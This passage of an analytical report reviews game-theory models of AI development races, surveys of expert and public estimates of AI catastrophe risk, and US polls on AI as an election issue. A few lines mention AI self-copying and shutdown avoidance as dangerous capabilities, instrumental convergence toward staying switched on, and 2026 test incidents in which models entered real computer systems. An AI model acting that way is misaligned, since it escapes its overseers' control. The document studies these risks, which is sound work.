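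The two developers could pause together if both read a public report that put the danger at 0.4, but both would race if each privately arrived at a figure very close to 0.4. In a standard global game, a player with a high enough reading would cooperate even alone. Players with slightly lower readings expect this and cooperate too, and the same reasoning repeats down to a dividing line, above which everyone cooperates. In this race, no estimate short of certainty would make a developer pause alone, so above 0.5 the two could still either both pause or both race.

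### Does a larger danger slow the race?

Economists and philosophers who have built models of AI races disagree about whether a worse catastrophe would make the players more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and has a probability *π* of doing so safely, which brings a prize worth *V*. If deployment goes wrong, both players lose *D*. In a race where the winner takes everything, their average payoffs are:

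- leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which is better. Leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*. Deployment is worth the risk only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

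For example, if *I* = 10, *π* = 0.5 and *D* = 100, a player deploys once the prize exceeds 20 but expects to gain only if it exceeds 120. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 220 and leaves the first at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss.

Tan then lets each player believe it is safer than its rival, and calls the result the "Saviour's Trap". Leading now has an extra advantage of *D* times the difference between the two probabilities of safe deployment. A player that gives itself a 60% chance and its rival 40% gains 20 from getting there first, which exceeds the cost of 10. It would deploy even if the system were worth nothing to it. Both players can believe they are the safer one, and the worse they believe the catastrophe would be, the more reason they have to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei,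 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In its model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, without that risk. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe each state loses *C*.

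When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses only if it expects the other to |
| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two dividing lines fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

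The paper assumes that both states put the same value on *C* and leaves differing beliefs to future work, but its thresholds show what could happen if the states disagreed. If one state puts *C* at 5 and the other at 1, the second races whatever the first does, and the first races in response, just as A and B did. If the first state puts *C* at 10 instead, it pauses even though the second races.

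Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence is mostly expert statements, polls and government safety institutes, none of which shows what value a government puts on *C*. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

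In a third model, a larger danger also favours restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed share *g* of their top speed. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which broadly means keeping level with safety.

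A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh represent the danger of racing as a single rate of disaster. When that rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable but permanent pacing is not. Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable but racing is not, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these thresholds, either can last, and the outcome again depends on what the firms expect of each other. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint.

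### Why the models disagree

A small change to the race between A and B explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a catastrophe gives each developer a payoff of −*D* instead of 0. If the rival is racing, the developer faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it races or pauses, so the size of *D* doesn't affect its choice. If the rival is pausing, the developer can avoid the catastrophe by pausing too. At *p* = 0.1, it gets 1 by pausing and 1.35 − 0.1*D* by racing, so it prefers to pause when *D* is above 3.5.

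Tan compares deploying first with deploying second, but never with nobody deploying. That comparison makes sense only for a player that is sure its rival won't stop. Tan makes a similar point about a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which players can cooperate once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He says those players choose before the race starts, while the players in his model are already racing. The practical question is therefore whether rivals who are already racing can still see each other slow down and respond.

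The models also differ in whether the danger depends on who wins. In the race between A and B and in Tan's basic model, it doesn't, so nobody gains by being careful alone. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, an evenly matched state that pauses while its rival races still has about an 18% chance of winning, and that win would be safe. A state that fears catastrophe enough will therefore pause on its own. Roussel's states give up speed to be safe, but a player in Tan's Saviour's Trap that thinks itself safer speeds up because it believes it can be both safer and first.

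Tan's solutions also rely on the players being alike. One is to make the player that deploys an unsafe system liable for 2*D*, the combined loss of both players, and to collect the money in advance. Tan admits that nobody could pay enough in advance to cover a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still help. The other is to share the prize. In the example with *D* = 100, the follower would have to receive about 45% of the prize for players to deploy only when their combined gain justified the risk. Two players with different estimates of *D* or *π* would disagree about how large the liability or the share should be.

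### Trust, secrecy and monitoring

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask what happens when firms doubt each other's rationality. In their model, two firms advance a technology at increasing risk, and a firm that stops cannot start again. If each can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster occurs.

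In the next version of the model, a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A rival that sees no danger would behave much the same way, so this is the closest of these models to a race between believers and sceptics. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or never stop. When trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

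Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for that news before stopping itself. In one illustration, each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The two can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes 2.5 units of time to arrive on average, but not if it takes 1. Cooperation becomes possible again once the average delay falls below about 0.56, because a firm that stops first can then count on a rational rival to respond quickly. An 8% chance is enough here only because the assumed danger makes racing almost worthless.

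Secrecy about unreleased systems causes a related problem. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and releasing it. During the delay, a firm can race unseen and build a lasting lead. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could effectively shorten it by reporting on internal models. Restraint may also spread when rivals can see it. The Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago describes a model in which a company that convincingly commits to slower, safer development leads its competitors to slow down too.

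It can also be dangerous for rivals to know each other's exact capabilities. A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggested that this knowledge could make bitter rivals less careful. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that the effect depends on how close a small lead comes to guaranteeing victory.

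In one model, two states of differing capability choose how much performance to give up for safety. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the probability that it avoids a disaster that would hit both states equally. If the states know each other's capabilities, they compete less when the gap between them is large and cut corners to get ahead when it is small. If capabilities are secret, a state that knows it is weak takes risks without knowing whether it needs to. Openness about capabilities is safer unless the race is highly decisive.

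A close race can be very dangerous in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. Suppose losing safely is worth only a tenth as much as winning. If the leader's advantage in capability is 0.45, the highest safety level it can choose without losing is 0.5. If its advantage is 0.09, that level falls to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm a mistaken belief can do. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, but instead of giving up, the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

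The same model can include states that disagree about how bad a disaster would be. A state that fears disaster more becomes less careful when its rival fears it less, as A did when facing B. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a difference between democracies and autocracies because they assume democracies mind disasters more, but the reasoning would apply to any two states with different views of the stakes.

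### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play an online race game for money. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model from the same line of work, developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and progress more slowly than those who ignore them.

Players acted as companies and raced in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, and averaged nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 each if they tied. A winner then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied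 by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

If both players chose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each would end with 59 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each would average about 61 points in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. Players often chose Unsafe in all three versions, even though racing together left both far worse off in the two riskier ones.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a 90% maximum than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. When the two were level and a player had last chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.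 People who started with Unsafe tended to choose it more later on.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. All these patterns came from exploratory analysis, and they don't establish that one player's move caused the next.

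The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, and everyone knew its maximum size. The experiment therefore tests how people respond to competition when the risk is their own, not how they behave when they share a danger and disagree about it. If players copy unsafe moves even when the risk is private, a shared danger would probably restrain them less, because some of the harm from racing would fall on others.

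AI systems are not a reliable substitute for human players in such experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on the same game. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices responded quite differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and presenting the game differently could change the models' choices.

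## How far do people disagree about AI risk, and why has evidence not settled it?

In the race between A and B, one developer put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other at 10%. Real estimates are much further apart. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts two estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or ruins its future for good. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it close to zero.

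People also disagree about which harm from AI matters most and who should deal with it, but they disagree most about the odds of disaster. They agree much more about who should deal with AI's harms, at least in the United States, where most of the surveys took place and where large majorities want the government to do more.

### How likely is a disaster?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In May and June 2026 they estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

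| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress would leave AI as only a capable assistant in 2030, while rapid progress would let it match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be and still give risk estimates several times apart, because they expect AI to progress at different rates.

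Without either assumption, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts these with an estimate of 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The institute presents the 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, but Amodei's public remark was about things going very badly, which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

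Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported much higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

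The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. These were the five most severe risks:

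| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The severity scores are almost identical, so their order means little. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The experts thought practical measures would more than halve the danger from racing, although Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high starting figures had more room to fall.

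Different definitions explain much of the gap between 0.3% and 21.5%. The lower figure is for AI killing a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, which is close to the Delphi figures.

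The Delphi experts were still the more worried group, since 50 deaths would not have counted as a catastrophe for them. Their figures are averages, which a few very high estimates can raise. People who must divide points among five levels may also put a few on each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for such a study may be unusually concerned.

### Experts and the public

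The public gave the smaller disaster a 35% chance by 2050, which was lower than the experts' estimate. Yet Americans are much more pessimistic than experts about AI in general. In a comparison the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts working in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. These findings are compatible, because an expert can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think a serious accident is likely.

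Americans' views now also differ by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. There was little sign of such a gap in June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

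Most of the change in worry about AI ending humanity seems to have come from liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so the evidence alone can't explain why only one became more worried. Political groups differ less over the pace of development. In July 2026, YouGov found that 68% of Democrats, 65% of Independents and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

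Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Half of American adults were more concerned than excited in June 2025, up from 37% in 2021. In South Korea, the figure was 16%. Pew did not survey China, the other country that leads AI development.

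### Which harm matters most?

Saeri and colleagues asked all their experts to pick the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by concentration of power on 23.5% and disinformation on 22.1%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this measure but twentieth by severity.

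In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Jobs are another common worry. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Pew's comparison, 64% of the public but only 39% of experts expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

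These differences make it harder to act together even when everyone is worried. A treaty on loss of control and retraining for truck drivers compete for the same money and legislative time, but each does little for people who mainly fear the harm the other addresses. A measure that addresses several harms at once, such as testing systems before release, should find supporters more easily.

### Who should act?

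The Delphi experts rated how responsible seven groups were for each risk on a five-point scale. For nearly all of the risks, the median was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. The companies that supply computing power and data were the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks.

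The experts agreed less about groups in the middle. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of answers matched the median exactly and at least 90% were within one point of it. By that standard, the experts agreed on 81% of the cases they rated extremely vulnerable but only 14% of those they rated moderately vulnerable. Better evidence could in principle settle who is exposed to a risk, but not whether a cloud company should be responsible for harm done by AI systems running on its computers, because that depends on what people consider fair.

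Many AI researchers would go further than the safeguards in the Delphi study. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

Americans broadly agree that the government should do more to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Democrats, Independents and Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing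 with China, President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

Two-thirds of Americans told CBS News that government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. In the October poll, few thought either main party would handle AI better than the other. People who doubt that the government will act effectively have less reason to press it to act, much as a developer that expects its rival to race ahead has less reason to pause.

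### Would better arguments close the gap?

Field suggests that many experts are sceptical of AI risk because they do not know the research on AI safety. Field's survey drew 111 responses from about 1,090 invitations, mostly from academics. It asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among experts who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who did not.

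Field describes two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can control, while the other expects future systems to act on goals of their own. Differences in knowledge are less closely linked to this disagreement than the paper's conclusion implies. Participants who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, which could explain some of the correlation. Field also had participants read a short passage about AI, and their opinions hardly changed.

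The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much tougher test of whether discussion helps. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community, a movement that gives high priority to AI risk.

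Over eight weeks in spring 2023, they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well by the end, but their estimates stayed far apart:

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
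| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 was released.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds and would usually be known by 2030. The best crux was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

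One of the institute's examples shows why a single question changes people's estimates so little. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%; otherwise, it will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two figures average 25%. This must be true for anyone with consistent beliefs, because someone who expected future evidence to reassure them would already be less worried.

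The two sides were also waiting for different evidence. Progress in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions would reassure the concerned group most. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would become more concerned if they saw lethal new technologies or demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The incidents of 2026, in which models entered real computer systems during tests, gave the sceptics some evidence of this kind, though none came close to a catastrophe.

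The two groups disagreed mostly about what happens after AI becomes very capable. Both thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups gave similar odds of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. Some sceptics considered a 1% risk this century alarmingly high.

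The experiment makes it unlikely that specialists disagree because they don't know the other side's arguments. It doesn't show that officials or voters without firm views would be equally hard to persuade, since these 22 people were chosen because they disagreed.

### Can track records settle it?

Another approach is to trust whoever has predicted AI best so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over the following period. Superforecasters and the public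 underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies tended to expect slightly too much.

This should lower confidence in anyone who dismisses the danger because they think very capable AI is far away. It is much weaker evidence about whether such AI would be dangerous, because a forecaster can correctly predict how AI will do in mathematics competitions and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the winning systems. Across all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk.

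### What optimists and pessimists argue about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the points where the arguments diverge. They used several AI models to extract 1,943 conclusions from what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models also identified the premises behind these conclusions, including some that the speakers left unstated, and two people checked a sample from thirty speakers. The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and identified the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved.

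| Type of root disagreement | Human extinction | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Present facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values: what is desirable | 11% | 7% | 33% |

Koçak and colleagues illustrate the extinction debate with LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and believes that good AI systems will help people defend themselves against bad ones, as spam filters do against spam. Yampolskiy thinks AI will keep modifying itself and that there will be no second chance after a failure, unlike in ordinary computer security. Surveying today's systems could not settle their disagreement, because it is about how future systems will behave.

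Much of the disagreement is about forecasts and causes, which is partly good news because research can test some causal claims and time will test the forecasts. Neither can test values, which matter much more in the debate about AI companions. There, the speakers disagree about whether a relationship with a machine is worth having even if it reduces loneliness.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and what they say in public may differ from what they think. The method could also miss disagreement about how much evidence a person should demand before acting, which is a question of values that people rarely state as a premise.

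People with the same evidence can give different estimates of AI risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains this with a die that has stars on some of its sides. Suppose somebody has seen a star on one side and none on two others, but has not seen the remaining three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6, and it could be as high as 4 in 6 if all the unseen sides have stars. CSET calls the lower figure "belief" and the higher one "plausibility". If a sceptic reports only the danger that has been shown and a pessimist includes the danger that nobody has ruled out, they may disagree less than their estimates suggest.

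### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions while these arguments continue. They risk acting needlessly if they move early and acting too late if they wait, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". It is hard to avoid because AI capabilities can advance quickly, while evidence about their dangers and about which safeguards work accumulates slowly.

Suppose a safeguard costs 2 units and would fully prevent a disaster costing 100. A government can adopt it now, or wait a year until it knows whether the danger is real. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a probability *w* that a real danger would strike within the year, waiting costs on average

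0.1 × [100*w* + 2(1 − *w*)].

This is more than 2, the cost of acting now, when *w* is above about 18%. For other beliefs about the danger, the results are:

| Chance that the danger is real | Acting now is better if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| 1% | never |
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 5% |

Two governments that both put the danger at 10% could therefore make opposite choices because one expects more warning than the other. The example makes waiting look better than it probably is, since a year of research would rarely settle the question. But it also favours early action by assuming that the safeguard works, when that is often as uncertain as the danger.

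### Who has to prove what?

Much of the argument about AI policy is over whether AI should be regulated like medicine or like most software. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, while most software can be sold unless somebody shows that it is harmful.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI rules should rest on scientific evidence and that governments should help produce it. They wanted policies that encourage companies to test models before release and disclose their safety practices, and that protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

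Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned the same year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to look for evidence against their own products. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into a danger that was already well established. Casper and colleagues concluded that regulation should first aim to uncover evidence, for instance by making developers document their systems and report incidents.

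The two papers agree that governments should make companies more open, but Casper and colleagues are more concerned about what happens while evidence is still lacking. If a lack of evidence counts as a reason not to regulate, a company can avoid regulation by not looking for evidence of risk. A duty to test and report removes that advantage and burdens companies much less than a ban, so even a government that doubts the danger might accept it.

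The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more of the burden of proof on those who want drastic measures. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new technology safely. They don't think anyone can estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on them. They prefer measures that would help in many possible futures, such as stronger computer security. They oppose restricting AI to a few companies because they think it would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

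By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario published the same month by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems taking over AI research, progress accelerating, and superintelligence arriving within a few years. If that is right, institutions won't have decades to adapt, and a government that waits for clear evidence will have almost no time to act on it.

The rapid progress that Todd describes fits *AI 2027* better, but it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument depends mostly on how quickly people adopt AI and hand decisions to it. They also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute described the best models as approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, which is consistent with either view. The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would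 be stronger if companies and governments gave AI control of important decisions without the delays they expect.

### Do interests explain the disagreement?

People often find it easier to believe what suits them. A developer that would lose money by slowing down has an incentive to doubt the danger, and a safety researcher whose job depends on the danger has an incentive to believe in it. In Tan's model of the race, each player could justify hurrying by believing it was the safer one. Large majorities in the CBS News poll thought AI companies promote the technology to gain power and to replace workers.

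Survey evidence linking people's views on AI risk to their work is mixed. In Field's survey, agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale among people in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. Yet people in industry were the least likely of the three groups to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The survey included fewer than twenty people from industry and about ten safety researchers, so it can't show much about either group. It also can't show whether people's work shaped their beliefs or their beliefs led them to choose the work.

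Social ties may matter as much as money. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could be conformity, though the Forecasting Research Institute thought it more likely that participants would take a respected colleague's change of mind to mean there was important new evidence. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements about forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity that evidence would do little to resolve. The growing gap between American liberals and conservatives may be an early sign of this.

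Some of the people with the most to gain from AI are worried about it, which self-interest alone would not predict. Amodei leads one of the largest AI companies and gives one of the higher estimates of the chance of disaster, and by October 2026 heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Warnings can make a product sound powerful, but they invite regulation. The superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration had no obvious stake in AI, yet their estimates were among the lowest.

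## Why does widespread worry about AI rank low among voters' priorities?

Many more Americans worry about AI than base their vote on it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A larger share, 86%, favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

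AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, got similar answers in the same week. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

Two weeks later, on 8–12 October, AP-NORC asked which issues were among the most important to people's votes in the elections of 3 November, which would decide control of Congress. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives these results:

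| Issue | Share calling it one of the most important |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The war with Iran | 64% |
| AI | 35% |

The article attributes these figures to all 1,119 adults in the poll, but they probably describe the 925 registered voters among them. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) reports results for all adults that are one to three points lower. The Associated Press's own report, *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (Peoples and Sanders, 2026), gives rounded figures for voters that fit the first four rows, but no figure for AI.

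### How the question changes the answer

People in the AP-NORC poll could name several issues, so the 35% who named AI include those for whom it came fourth or fifth. Pollsters who make people choose between issues get much lower figures.

In June, the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) showed voters a list of issues and asked which were the biggest and second biggest facing the country. Only 1% put AI first and 3% put it second. Two other polls let voters answer in their own words. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name the one issue they would most like their local candidates for Congress to talk about. AI was not among the issues named by at least 4% of them. In October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters for the most important problem facing the country and sorted their answers into categories. AI had no category of its own, and the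 "other" category came to 2%.

| Poll | What voters had to do | AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Say which issues are among the most important | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Echelon Insights | Choose two issues from a list | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Echelon Insights | First choice only | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Pew Research Center | Name one issue without a list | Under 4% | Economic issues, 29% |
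| The Economist/YouGov | Name one problem without a list | Probably 2% or less | Inflation, 22% |

The last figure for AI is uncertain because somebody who wrote that AI was taking people's jobs may have ended up under "the economy".

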